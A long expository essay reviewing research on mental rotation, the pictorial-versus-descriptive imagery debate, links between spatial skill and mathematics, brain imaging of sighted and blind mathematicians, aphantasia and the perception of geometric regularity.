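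The mismatched objects were mirror images of each other, with the same parts joined at the same angles. People therefore couldn't spot a mismatch by looking for an obvious difference, such as an extra bend, and had to compare the whole shapes.

For matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects. People took about 1 second when the objects had the same orientation and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when the orientations differed by 180°. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate of rotation at roughly 60° per second, although a rise of 3 to 5 seconds over 180° implies individual rates between 36° and 60° per second. Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong.

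Some pairs of objects differed by a turn in the plane of the page, like the hand of a clock, and others by a turn in depth, like a revolving door. Only a turn in depth changes the lengths and angles of the lines in the drawing. Yet people took about the same time with both kinds of turn, which suggests that they were comparing the three-dimensional objects rather than the flat drawings. All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

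Participants must have spent some of the time deciding which way to turn the object. But when they knew the axis and direction in advance, they were at most 20% faster, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively attributed the other 80% of the time to the rotation itself.

A later experiment tested whether an imagined object passes through the orientations in between, since a straight line on a graph doesn't prove that it does. Researchers worked out what orientation a person's imagined shape should have reached at a given moment, and displayed a test shape at that orientation. People responded equally quickly whatever the orientation was, even if the researchers had not tested it before. When the test shape appeared at a different orientation, response time rose linearly with the angle between it and the expected one. These results are hard to explain unless the imagined shape passes through intermediate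 orientations.

### Pictures or descriptions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shepard regarded his results as evidence that some thinking is analogue and intrinsically spatial, but other researchers challenged this interpretation. The best-known dispute was between Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn. Kosslyn argued that a mental image works like a picture, with each part of the image standing for a part of the object and distances within the image corresponding to distances within the object. Pylyshyn argued that people reason about imagined scenes with the same kind of structured descriptions they use for everything else. On his view, when someone imagines a cup on a table, the mental representation is more like the statement "the cup is on the table, left of the lamp" than like a photograph, even if it feels like seeing.

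In one of Kosslyn's experiments, people memorized a map of a fictional island with several places marked on it. With the map out of sight, they concentrated on one place, heard the name of another, and imagined a speck moving to it. The further apart the places were on the map, the longer people took. In another experiment, people imagined a rabbit next to either an elephant or a fly. They were slower to find the rabbit's features when it was next to the elephant, where they imagined it smaller. A list of facts about rabbits has no size, so Kosslyn thought the picture-like account explained these results better.

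Pylyshyn replied that the participants might be acting out what they knew about the world. People know that a moving speck takes longer to cover a longer distance, and when asked to imagine one, they may think they should reproduce its timing too. When people used the remembered map to judge the compass direction from one place to another, the distance between the places did not affect how long they took. Pylyshyn also found that the speed of mental rotation depended on which part of the figure people then had to compare. If they were rotating the whole figure as a rigid picture, the speed should have been the same for every comparison.

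Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker tested whether the distance effect would occur without instructions to imagine movement. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, and displayed an arrow. People took longer to confirm that the arrow pointed to where a dot had been when that dot was farther from the arrow. Pylyshyn's explanation is less convincing here because nobody had asked the participants to simulate a journey.

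Even so, response times cannot settle what format a mental image has. A computer can rotate a shape by 10° or by 170° in a single operation of the same length, whether it stores the shape as a list of coordinates or as a picture. Theories based on descriptions and theories based on pictures therefore both have to explain why people would rotate images in small steps. Funt (1983) derived the straight-line result from the constraints of parallel processing rather than from the image's format. John Anderson had argued in 1978 that response times depend on both a representation and the process that operates on it, so a theorist can often make one format imitate the other by changing the process.

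The timing experiments are good evidence for spatial representations, because angles and distances in the imagined scene predict how long people take. They are much weaker evidence that these representations are pictorial. Kosslyn and his colleagues later used brain imaging to support the pictorial account, but Pylyshyn argued that the results did not show picture-like images in the brain.

### The kind of image matters

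Teachers sometimes advise pupils to picture a word problem before solving it. Mary Hegarty and Maria Kozhevnikov found in 1999 that this can help or hinder them, depending on what they picture. They asked schoolboys to solve word problems and describe how they had done it, then sorted the images the boys reported into two types. *Schematic* images showed the spatial relations in the problem, while *pictorial* images showed what its people and objects looked like.

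In one problem of this kind, a man plants a tree at each end of a 15-metre path and one every 5 metres in between. A pupil who simply divides 15 by 5 gets three, the number of gaps between the trees. A schematic image might be a line with marks at 0, 5, 10 and 15, which makes it easy to count four trees. A pictorial image might show the man digging, with a few leafy trees behind him, which adds detail but doesn't help the pupil count.

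Boys who more frequently used schematic images solved more of the problems and scored higher on one test of spatial ability. Those who more frequently used pictorial images solved fewer problems. Researchers later compared 66 sixth-graders with learning disabilities, average attainment or exceptional ability. The gifted pupils used the most visual-spatial representations of any kind.

These findings rest on what children said about their own thinking, and they don't establish that schematic images caused the better answers. A boy who had no idea how to solve the tree problem might have described the man and his trees because he had nothing else to describe. But the findings do explain why earlier researchers, who treated all mental imagery as one thing, struggled to connect it with success in mathematics. Vivid pictures are associated with less success and accurate layouts with more, so averaging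 the two hides both relationships.

### Do people with better spatial skills do better at mathematics?

People with stronger spatial skills tend to do better at mathematics, though the relationship is moderate. In *Examining the relations between spatial skills and mathematical performance*, Atit, Power and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 45 articles and found an average correlation of 0.36 between the two. Differences in spatial skill therefore account for about 13% of the variation in mathematics scores (0.36 squared). The correlation did not depend significantly on gender or school grade.

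Some of the correlation between spatial and mathematical skill reflects more general abilities. People who reason well about unfamiliar problems, or who have strong verbal skills, tend to do better on tests of both. When Atit and colleagues controlled for these abilities, the correlation shrank but did not disappear.

Individual studies sometimes report much stronger links. Oostermeijer, Boonen and Jolles (2014), in *The relation between children's constructive play activities, spatial ability*, tested 128 Dutch sixth-graders and found a correlation of 0.55 between mental rotation and success on 14 word problems. They also asked parents how often their children had played with Lego, blocks and jigsaws, and estimated that rotation skill explained about a third of the link between this play and success on the word problems. That estimate is uncertain because data on play were available for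 only 73 children, and the estimated effect of play on rotation was too imprecise to rule out zero.

"Spatial skill" covers several abilities, and how well each one predicts mathematics can depend on age. *First demonstration of effective spatial training for near transfer to spatial performance* (Gilligan, Thomas and Farran, 2019) describes earlier work in which *spatial scaling* was the best spatial predictor of mathematics between the ages of 6 and 10. Spatial scaling is the ability to match positions across two spaces of different sizes, as when someone uses a map. Mental rotation predicted mathematics only at ages 6 to 8. Children's scores at age 3 on copying small arrangements of shapes and blocks accounted for 27% of the variation in their mathematical problem solving at age 5.

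### Training spatial skills

A correlation cannot show whether practising spatial tasks would improve a child's mathematics. To test this, researchers train some people and compare them with others. They call improvement on the practised skill *near transfer*, improvement on other spatial skills *intermediate transfer*, and improvement in mathematics *far transfer*.

There is little doubt that training improves spatial skills and that the gains transfer to other spatial tasks. *The malleability of spatial skills* (2013) combines 217 studies and reports that trained groups outperformed untrained ones by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. An average trained person would therefore score higher than about 68% of an untrained group, instead of 50%. The gains didn't fade when the final test was delayed, and they extended to spatial tasks that people had not practised.

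Far transfer is weaker. Researchers pooled 29 controlled studies of spatial training, with 3,765 participants, and found that trained groups outperformed control groups in mathematics by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. An advantage of that size would put the average trained person ahead of about 61% of an untrained group. Participants were aged 3 to 20, and older ones benefited more. Training with physical materials worked better than computer exercises, and the advantage was larger on mathematics that closely resembled the training. The type of control group made no detectable difference, and the researchers found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the average.

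In this analysis, studies that improved spatial skill more did not produce larger gains in mathematics, and neither did studies with longer training. The first result doesn't fit the obvious explanation that spatial training helps mathematics by improving spatial skill, though with only 29 studies, the analysis could have missed a real relationship.

Studies of similar training have also had different results. As Gilligan and colleagues recount, Cheng and Mix gave children aged 6 to 8 a single 40-minute session of mental rotation training, and the children then did better on problems with a missing number, such as 4 + __ = 9. Hawes and colleagues then gave children of the same age 15 sessions of computerized rotation training. The children got better at rotation but not at arithmetic, including the missing-number problems. Cheng and Mix had taught small groups with physical shapes and tested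 them immediately, whereas Hawes and colleagues had trained whole classes with a points system and tested them a week later. Any of these differences could explain why the second study found no improvement in arithmetic. If the delay explains it, the benefit in the first study was short-lived.

Gilligan, Thomas and Farran ran a more tightly controlled trial with 250 eight-year-olds at six London schools. They randomly assigned the children to train in mental rotation, spatial scaling or, as a control, word reading. Half of each group watched an instructional video, and the other half practised with feedback. The training usually lasted only three or four minutes.

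Rotation training improved children's performance on rotation and the missing-number problems, but not on spatial scaling. Scaling training improved scaling and rotation, and made children more accurate at placing numbers on a line from 0 to 100, but did not help with missing numbers. The effects on mathematics were small, about 0.24 standard deviations each. The control group became less accurate on the number line between the two tests, which widened the gap between it and the scaling group. The children's expectations of the training and their engagement with it did not explain the gains.

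This pattern is better evidence of cause and effect than a general improvement would be, because greater motivation alone would not explain why rotation helped with one kind of problem and scaling with another. But the children took the final tests within five minutes of finishing the training, so a few minutes of turning shapes may have prompted them to try a useful strategy without giving them a lasting skill.

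### Larger trials, and lessons with Lego

Karolinska Institutet's *These cognitive exercises help children boost their math skills, study shows* (2021) describes a trial in which Nicholas Judd and Torkel Klingberg compared different kinds of training in more than 17,000 Swedish children aged 6 to 8. The children used an app for 20 or 33 minutes a day over seven weeks. They all spent about half their time on number-line exercises and the rest on a randomly assigned mixture of rotation and tangram puzzles, working-memory tasks and non-verbal reasoning.

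Every group improved in mathematics. Reasoning training helped most, followed by working-memory training and then rotation training, which was closest to Shepard and Metzler's task. All three kinds of training were spatial. In the working-memory task, children reproduced a sequence of dots on a grid, and in the reasoning task they completed sequences of spatial patterns. The trial therefore doesn't show that non-spatial training works better than spatial training.

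The trial cannot show how much any of them helped compared with no training, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group that did only mathematics, so more number-line practice may have been a better use of the time than the cognitive exercises. Karolinska Institutet disclosed that Klingberg is the unpaid chief scientific officer of the foundation that owns the app.

A University of Surrey team in England has used Lego for spatial training. It first ran a lunchtime club in which 198 children aged 7 to 9 built models from diagrams, and found some evidence of better arithmetic. It then moved the model-building into mathematics lessons, in a programme called SPACE, and trained teachers to give prompts such as "try turning the brick in your mind" (University of Surrey, 2023).

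Farran, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher delivered block construction training improves children's mathematics performance*, compared 409 children aged 6 and 7 who completed a block construction programme with 103 who had their usual lessons (104 according to the University of Surrey's summary of the study, *Spatial Cognition to Enhance Mathematical Learning (SPACE)*). After twelve sessions over six weeks, the trained children had improved more than the others in spatial ability and mathematics, but not in spatial language. The result is encouraging because ordinary teachers delivered the lessons to whole classes. But the researchers did not randomly assign children to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The benefit could also have come from newly trained teachers and an enjoyable new activity rather than from spatial thinking, because the comparison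 group had only ordinary lessons.

In *SPAtial Cognition to Enhance mathematical learning (SPACE)*, Hall, Verdugo and colleagues (2025) report an independent study of the programme in 15 schools with 415 pupils. They wanted to judge whether it was practical and ready for a full trial, not to measure its effect. Teachers found it easy to deliver and thought it had improved their pupils' spatial skills and spatial language. They disagreed about whether this would lead to better mathematics, and some worried that the sessions took time from normal teaching. The tests took much longer than planned, and Hall and colleagues judged them unsuitable in their current form. Farran and colleagues measured spatial language and found no advantage over the control group, which is a reason for caution about the teachers' other impressions too.

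Block play has also failed to produce clear benefits. *The Extent to Which Different Executive Function Skills Mediate the Spatial-Math Link* (Geer, Devlin and colleagues, 2026) used data from a trial in which some American preschoolers played with blocks in small groups for sixteen 15-minute sessions. These children tended to do better than the others on spatial, numerical and related tests, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

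### Why the two might be connected

Geer and colleagues used the same preschool data to examine whether spatial and mathematical tasks are connected because both require *executive function*, the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour. They tested 242 children from low-income families in the autumn and again in the spring. In the spatial test, children copied arrangements of shapes and Lego bricks. Three executive skills each statistically explained part of the link between early spatial scores and later number skills: switching between rules for sorting cards, doing the opposite of an instruction (such as touching their toes when told to touch their head), and planning moves in a puzzle. When one analysis included all three, only the first two still explained part of the link.

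Geer and colleagues call this full mediation because the remaining link between spatial and number skills was not statistically significant. But its size was 0.10, compared with 0.14 in an analysis that allowed only for working memory, and a sample of 242 is too small to distinguish a weak link from none. An earlier study of children aged 4 to 11 had found that executive function did not explain the link. Executive function probably explains some of the link in young children, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

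It is unclear whether working memory explains the link between spatial reasoning and mathematics. Rotating a shape and solving 4 + __ = 9 both require people to keep something in mind while changing it, and the Swedish children who practised remembering dots improved more than those who practised rotation. In the preschool study, working memory explained almost nothing, but the test was too easy to be informative, with average scores above 13.5 out of 16.

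Learning mathematics may also improve spatial skill. Geer, Barroso and Ganley (2026), in *Bidirectional Relations Between Spatial and Mathematics Skills in Elementary School Children*, tested 647 first-graders in Florida at the beginning and end of a school year. A child one standard deviation ahead in mathematics in the autumn was about 0.21 standard deviations ahead in mental rotation in the spring, after allowing for autumn rotation scores, age, gender and family background. The corresponding figure for rotation predicting later mathematics was 0.10. This second figure stayed about the same size, but was no longer statistically significant, when the analysis corrected for measurement error in both tests.

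Mathematics may appear to have the stronger influence only because the rotation test was considerably less reliable than the mathematics test, and an unreliable test tends to look like a poor predictor. Two rounds of testing also cannot rule out some other lasting difference between the children that affects both skills. Influence in both directions is still plausible, because school mathematics gives children regular practice with shapes, lengths and number lines.

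A more specific explanation is that some mathematical tasks use the same mental operations as some spatial ones. To place 50 on a line from 0 to 100, a child has to judge a proportion, as when finding the matching point on a smaller map. To solve 4 + __ = 9, a child might imagine moving the 4 to the other side and changing its sign. The London trial supports this explanation because each kind of training helped with problems that seem to use the same operation. The explanation would also account for why training helps more with mathematics that resembles the training.

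People may also use spatial thinking to set out problems that aren't about space. *Cognitive Foundations of Early Mathematics* describes this as a "mental blackboard" for arranging the quantities in a word problem before calculating. Doz, Cotič and Passolunghi (2023) found that pupils who drew an accurate bar diagram did better on word problems than pupils who drew nothing, while drawing an inaccurate diagram was associated with worse performance. The difference was greatest when the wording suggested the wrong operation. In "Anna has 8 marbles, 3 more than Ben", for instance, the word "more" suggests addition, but a pupil who draws Anna's bar longer than Ben's can see that Ben has 5.

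On this account, children could benefit from spatial lessons by learning which layout suits a problem, even if they became no faster at turning shapes in their heads. That would fit the finding that schematic images work better than pictorial ones, and could explain why larger spatial gains haven't brought larger gains in mathematics. To test this directly, researchers would need to teach some children to rotate shapes and others to draw the relations in a problem, then compare both groups with children who spent the same time on ordinary mathematics.

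## What the brains of sighted and blind mathematicians show

Most studies linking spatial skill to mathematics have tested children on arithmetic and word problems. Brain imaging can show which regions professional mathematicians use when they think about advanced topics, and whether those regions also handle language, numbers or space. Studies of blind mathematicians, and of people who say they have no mental images, test more directly whether this kind of thinking needs vision.

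### Fifteen mathematicians in a scanner

*Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 humanities specialists who had the same level of education but had taken no mathematics courses since high school. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

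The participants listened to 90 short statements with only a small cross to look at. After each one they had four seconds to think, then pressed a button for "true", "false" or "meaningless". Seventy-two statements were mathematical, 18 each from algebra, analysis (the theory behind calculus), geometry and topology (the study of properties that survive stretching and bending). One was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant". The other 18 were about nature and history, including one about whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who couldn't pay their debts. The meaningless statements were grammatical but combined words from unrelated statements.

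The mathematicians correctly classified 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements, where guessing would give 33%. The humanities specialists got 64% right on general knowledge but only 37% on mathematics. The mathematicians recognised nonsense easily but were only modestly better than chance at telling true statements from false ones, which isn't surprising with four seconds to think. The scans therefore show brain activity while people evaluate mathematical claims, and are little help in understanding how they construct proofs.

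While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the intraparietal sulcus (a groove towards the top and back), the inferior temporal cortex (low down on the sides) and parts of the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead). It stayed high for about 15 seconds. General-knowledge statements activated regions that earlier studies had linked to word meaning, but not this network. In the humanities specialists, mathematical statements produced a different pattern, partly resembling their response to meaningless general-knowledge statements.

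All four branches activated the same network, although Amalric and Dehaene had thought that geometry and topology might depend on spatial skills, and algebra, with its nested expressions, on language. Geometry produced slightly more activity than the others towards the back of the parietal and temporal regions. Statements that the mathematicians later rated as easy to picture produced more activity at two sites on the left side of the brain, one in the inferior temporal cortex and one near the visual areas.

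Difficulty doesn't explain the contrast with general knowledge. The mathematicians rated the mathematical statements as harder overall (52 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 40 for general knowledge), but mainly because absurd statements about history are easy to dismiss. Among meaningful statements, the ratings were 54 and 49, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Amalric and Dehaene also found more activity in the same regions for the mathematical statements that each person found easy than for the general-knowledge statements that person found hard.

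### Separate from language, but not from symbols

Amalric and Dehaene checked whether language contributed by examining seven regions on the left side of the brain that earlier work had linked to sentence processing. They used a separate scan to find the parts of each region that responded to sentences in each participant. None of these parts responded more to mathematics than to general knowledge during the thinking period, and several responded less. One nearby area, the left angular gyrus, responded differently to meaningful and meaningless mathematics in the mathematicians, but only while they were listening. It seems that language regions help people take in a mathematical statement and that other regions then do most of the processing.

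The results apply to expert adults, and Amalric and Dehaene note that language may still matter while children are learning mathematical concepts. The results also don't show that people can think mathematically without symbols. The network overlapped with areas that responded when participants looked at numerals or solved subtractions such as 7 − 2. Some of the inferior temporal areas also responded to written formulas, more strongly in mathematicians. The overlap wasn't due to numbers in the statements, because excluding the few statements that referred to numbers, even indirectly, barely changed the results.

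G. H. Hardy said that he thought in words and formulae, but the scans suggest that the brain handles the two differently. Formulae and sentences are both symbolic, so mathematicians could still think largely in symbols even if they don't rely on language regions.

### Does the network make mathematics spatial?

Parts of the parietal lobe also guide eye and hand movements, keep locations in memory and respond during mental rotation. But the region handles numbers too, so its activity during algebra doesn't show that mathematicians are reasoning spatially. Amalric and Dehaene thought it more likely that higher mathematics integrates numerical, ordinal, logical and spatial concepts.

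The network also coincides with the *multiple-demand system*, a set of regions that become active during many kinds of effortful problem solving. These regions might respond whenever someone has to keep several things in mind and combine them, whatever the subject. Amalric and Dehaene doubted that the network is completely general, because equally difficult questions about history and nature did not activate it, and even meaningless mathematical statements activated it more than meaningful statements of general knowledge did.

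This argument is weaker than it looks because two tasks can be equally difficult for different reasons. Judging a claim about ancient Greece mostly requires recalling facts and seeing what they imply, while judging one about compact groups may require holding definitions in mind and working through their consequences. A better comparison would use non-mathematical puzzles that require as much step-by-step work. In *Mathematical brains*, an excerpt from his book *Seeing the Mind*, Dehaene describes a "specialized circuit for mathematical knowledge" in mathematicians, but the original study states explicitly that it does not claim these regions are specific to mathematics.

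Even finding a region that handled only spatial tasks would not reveal the format of its representations. Each measurement in the study averaged the activity of many thousands of neurons in a cube of brain 1.5 mm across. That average could rise in the same way whether the neurons encode an image, a layout or a list of relations, which is why brain scans didn't settle the dispute between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn either. The study does show that algebra and geometry share resources and that those resources lie mostly outside the language regions.

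### Three blind mathematicians

If the mathematical network develops through seeing shapes and written symbols, people who learned mathematics without sight should use different brain regions. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, scanned the brains of three blind men with careers in mathematics or computer science. One (A) lost his sight gradually between the ages of 3 and 10, another (B) lost his at 11, and the third (C) was blind from birth.

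In the first experiment, all three heard the difficult statements from the earlier study. In the second, they judged whether simpler statements were true or false, such as that any equilateral triangle can be divided into two right-angled triangles. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

| | Difficult mathematics | General knowledge | Simple geometry | Complex numbers |
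|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.7% | 62.5% | 100% | 75% |
| B | 78.6% | 73.3% | 87.5% | 80% |
| C | 44.4% | 64.3% | 83.3% | 50% |
| Sighted mathematicians | 63% | 65% | 79.9% | 80.6% |

The percentages for geometry and complex numbers come from few statements, so the blind men's higher scores in geometry may be due to chance. The blind and sighted groups both averaged 78.6% over the whole second experiment.

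A and B activated the same parietal, temporal and prefrontal network as sighted mathematicians in both experiments. C, who had less mathematical training than the others, showed very little activity during the difficult statements but activated the network on both sides of the brain during the simpler ones. Amalric and colleagues concluded that the network can develop without visual experience. An earlier study also supports this conclusion for basic mathematics, since adults blind from birth used much the same regions as sighted people when they did mental arithmetic. The conclusion is less secure for advanced mathematics, because A and B had learned the basics while they could still see, and C found the advanced statements hard.

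The blind men also showed activity in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which processes vision in sighted people. They may have been forming mental images. A, who reported finding more of the mathematics easy to picture than B or C did, also had the most occipital activity. But the sighted mathematicians found many statements easy to picture too, without showing this extra activity. The brain may instead reuse the visual cortex's maps of the visual field to represent layouts learned in other ways. Or the region may take on unrelated functions when it receives no signals from the eyes, since in people blind from birth it also responds to sentences. Amalric and colleagues said that data from three people weren't enough to choose between these explanations.

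### Geometry by touch

*The World of Blind Mathematicians* (2002), an article in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, describes several blind mathematicians who did outstanding work. Leonhard Euler produced about half of his roughly 850 works after he went blind. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight in his first year and later held Newton's professorship at Cambridge. Louis Antoine, blinded in the First World War at 29, used a "necklace" of points to prove that a surface equivalent to a sphere can sit in space in such a way that no smooth deformation of space will turn it into an ordinary sphere. When a colleague asked him what this surface looked like, Antoine said he couldn't visualise it.

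The colleague was Bernard Morin, who went blind at six and became known for showing how to turn a sphere inside out. In this problem, the surface may pass through itself but may not tear or crease. Stephen Smale had proved in 1959 that this was possible, but constructing the motion from his proof seemed too complicated. Morin built on ideas from Arnold Shapiro and Marcel Froissart to work out the motion in the 1960s, and he made clay models of the stages so that sighted colleagues could draw them.

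In *A Tribute to Bernard Morin (1931-2018)*, Apéry and Francis (2020) recall that the models showed only the outside of the surface, and that only Morin could describe in detail how the cavities inside it changed. The model for the halfway stage has nine chambers. François Apéry once told Morin about a barely visible ripple in a computer image of a related surface. Morin thought for a quarter of an hour, then said exactly where the ripple must be and correctly predicted that it would disappear as the surface continued to deform.

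Morin distinguished a "time-like" imagination, which proceeds step by step, from a "space-like" one, which takes in information all at once. He said he had never been good at computing and that blindness had made this worse. He thought his spatial imagination came from touch: "You act on objects with your hands, not with your eyes." After handling a model for a couple of hours, he could remember its shape for years. He also had a few visual memories from early childhood, including a kaleidoscope and a landscape painting, so his case doesn't show what someone who had never seen could do.

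Many blind mathematicians choose geometry. Emmanuel Giroux, who is one of them, said this is because long calculations are hard to keep track of in Braille, whereas a geometer can hold the essential information in mind. He said pictures are a way to represent mathematical objects but not a way of thinking about them. Lawrence Baggett, who has been blind since he was five, works in analysis and has never been very good at geometry. He didn't see why sight would make it any easier to visualise a four-dimensional sphere. Both men are exceptional and describe their own thinking, so their accounts show what is possible without sight but not how common it is.

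### Rotating shapes without mental pictures

Some sighted people also report having no pictures in their minds. Researchers call this *aphantasia* and usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to visualise scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate how vivid the images are. According to *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025), 1% to 4% of people have it. If people solve mental rotation problems by watching a mental picture turn, people with aphantasia should find them very difficult.

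*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) found that people with aphantasia are at least as accurate as others at mental rotation but tend to take longer. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and Pearson, 2024), people with and without aphantasia did two rotation tasks, one of which used block shapes like those of Shepard and Metzler. The aphantasia group was slower but more accurate. In both groups, response times rose steadily with the angle between the shapes.

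Kay and colleagues also asked people how they had done the tasks. Those with ordinary imagery generally said they had imagined turning the object, while those with aphantasia favoured analytic strategies, applying logical criteria without picturing a turn. If these reports are accurate, analytic strategies can also produce a straight-line rise in response times.

*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that MX, a man who had suddenly lost the ability to form mental images, was as accurate as other people on a rotation task, but that his response times, unlike theirs, hardly changed between 40° and 160°. He said he had visually compared the angles between objects. When researchers later tested him on rotated letters, his response times did depend on the angle, except when the letters were mirror-reversed. MX may therefore have changed strategy to suit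 the task, and the same could be true of people whose averaged response times rise in a straight line with the angle.

Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, has another explanation. He distinguishes imagery of how objects look from imagery of where things are, and argues that many people with aphantasia lack only the first kind. The usual questionnaire measures vividness and so misses the second. In one study he discusses, people with aphantasia drew fewer objects from memory than others, but placed them just as accurately. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) describes another study, in which people imagined objects, faces and layouts and answered questions about them. People with aphantasia were as accurate as everyone else, but slower in every category except space.

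This account fits the distinction between pictorial and spatial representations, because someone can represent a layout without picturing how it looks. Kay and colleagues' findings suggest that some people don't imagine a layout either, and instead compare features one at a time. Both explanations could be right for different people or tasks. People with aphantasia may also form images without being aware of them, so the evidence against a need for conscious pictures is stronger than the evidence against a need for any pictorial processing. The tasks involved rotating blocks, so the findings may not extend to proving theorems.

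### What blindness leaves in place

Blind people can do outstanding work in geometry, and people with aphantasia can solve standard mental rotation problems without conscious images. But neither group learned about space from words alone. Blind people handle objects, walk through rooms and hear where sounds come from, and people with aphantasia can see.

Lev Pontryagin, a leading topologist who lost his sight at 14, came unusually close to learning advanced mathematics through language alone. His mother, who had no mathematical training, read scientific works aloud to him, and they invented names for the symbols, such as "tails down" for the set intersection sign. But he had been able to see for 14 years, and he continued to move around and touch things. A text-only model has no comparable experience to connect with the words, so the success of blind mathematicians doesn't show that such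 a model could learn what they know.

### Geometry without lessons

People also recognise a good deal of geometry without being taught it. In 2006, Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Elizabeth Spelke reported tests with the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people who had no formal education in geometry. Participants looked for the odd one out among several images, such as a pair of non-parallel lines among pairs of parallel ones. Other sets tested length, right angles and curvature.

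Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* that the Mundurucu recognised many of these concepts without help. They were less accurate than schooled adults, but tended to find the same problems easy or hard as those adults and Western preschool children did. This suggests that people share some basic sense of geometry whatever their schooling. It doesn't show that the sense is innate, because everyone in the study had years of experience with objects and surfaces. Finding an image that doesn't belong is also much easier than explaining why a theorem is true.

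### Shapes as short programs

Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and their colleagues propose that people encode shapes as short programs in an internal "language of thought". These would resemble programs in Logo, a computer language in which children draw by telling a pointer to move and turn. The commands below illustrate the idea.

```
Square:     repeat 4 times: forward 1, turn 90°
Rectangle:  repeat 2 times: forward 2, turn 90°, forward 1, turn 90°
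Irregular:  forward 5, turn 80°, forward 4, turn 110°, forward 3, join to start
```

The program for the square needs one length, one angle and an instruction to repeat, while the program for the irregular shape needs a separate number for almost every step because none of the shape's sides or angles match. According to this account, people find regular shapes easier to recognise and remember because their programs are shorter.

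Sablé-Meyer and colleagues tested whether people are sensitive to regularity using 11 four-sided shapes, ranging from a square to a quadrilateral with no parallel sides, right angles or equal sides. Participants had to pick the odd one out of six shapes. Five were identical apart from size and orientation, and the sixth had one corner moved by a fixed distance. People made errors less than 5% of the time with squares or rectangles, and more than 40% of the time with irregular shapes. Preschoolers also did better with regular shapes, as did Himba adults in Namibia who had no formal Western education, but baboons trained on the same task did not.

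A simple model can explain the human results. It represents each shape as a list of ones and zeros for whether it has features such as parallel sides, equal sides, equal angles and right angles, and counts the entries that differ between the original shape and the altered one. Suppose the bottom-right corner of a square moves from (1, 0) to (1.3, 0) and the others stay at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The square loses one pair of parallel sides, two right angles and the equality of its four sides, so the altered shape is easy to find. An irregular quadrilateral has none of these features, and moving one of its corners usually produces another irregular quadrilateral.

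The baboons' results fitted the predictions of a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition system that compares pictures by many continuous measurements and has no list of geometrical features. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues concluded that humans and baboons share this kind of visual processing, to which humans add a symbolic stage. They may be right, but a failure by trained animals is hard to interpret. Researchers also dispute a recent report that crows recognise quadrilaterals much as people do.

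Adriano and colleagues repeated the test by touch. Nine adults blind from birth and 13 blindfolded sighted adults had 25 seconds to feel six raised outlines on a plastic card and find the odd one out. Both groups did better with regular shapes, and the effect was stronger in the blind participants. People can therefore become sensitive to geometrical regularity without ever seeing a shape.

The evidence that blind people use a symbolic code is weaker. The list of features predicted their results somewhat better than the image-recognition network did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The shapes that blind adults found difficult by touch were mostly the ones that sighted adults found difficult by eye, and the sighted adults' error rates accounted for 54% of the variation in the blind adults' error rates. But the baboons' error rates also accounted for 54% of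 that variation, although they varied much less from shape to shape. Such correlations can't show that the blind participants used a specifically human code.

### Where the contrast between spatial and symbolic blurs

Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, looked for the two proposed stages in brain activity. They found that simple shapes such as triangles and squares produced less activity than faces, houses or tools in the visual areas that recognise objects, but more activity in parietal and temporal areas close to the mathematical network. The pattern held in adults and, broadly, in six-year-olds. They warn that overlapping activity does not necessarily mean the brain uses the same process for shapes and mathematics.

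They also used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, while adults watched the 11 quadrilaterals. At each moment, they measured how similar the brain's responses to different shapes were and compared this with the similarities each model predicted. The match with the image-recognition network peaked 84 milliseconds after a shape appeared, and the match with the list of features peaked at 232 milliseconds. They would expect this timing if the brain first processes the shape as an image and then works out its geometrical properties.

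Their model, however, lists features and contains no programs for drawing shapes, so its success supports the idea that people classify shapes by all-or-nothing properties more than the idea that they store drawing instructions. Larger image-recognition networks also matched the brain data about as well as the two models combined. One of them, ConvNeXT, has about 800 million adjustable numbers and learned from two billion images, which probably included many human drawings of shapes. A system that calculates with continuous quantities can therefore learn to treat shapes as if it had a list of discrete features, and a good match between such a list and the brain data doesn't prove that the brain stores one.

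If the program account is right, a person's immediate geometric intuition that a square is regular would have a symbolic basis. The instruction "repeat 4 times: forward 1, turn 90°" represents a square by convention, and its symbols are not arranged like one. But following the instruction, in imagination or with a pencil, produces a path with the spatial relations of a square. Someone could store a square as a program and convert it into a spatial layout only when a task requires one, such as working out where a corner goes after a turn.

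The features themselves are also hard to classify as spatial or symbolic. "These two sides are parallel" describes a spatial relation, yet it is either true or false, like a statement in a proof. Euclid never relied on a figure for exact facts such as equal angles, but people looking at a rough square seem to do so, treating nearly equal angles as equal and nearly parallel sides as parallel. This makes the shape easier to remember and describe, but it discards the small differences that show the drawing isn't quite square.

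## How text can carry spatial structure

Some text, such as a table of coordinates or a Logo program, specifies a layout explicitly. Ordinary prose can also carry a layout that no single sentence describes. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, so counts of how often two place names appear together can be used to estimate roughly how far apart the places are, and those distances are enough to draw a rough map.

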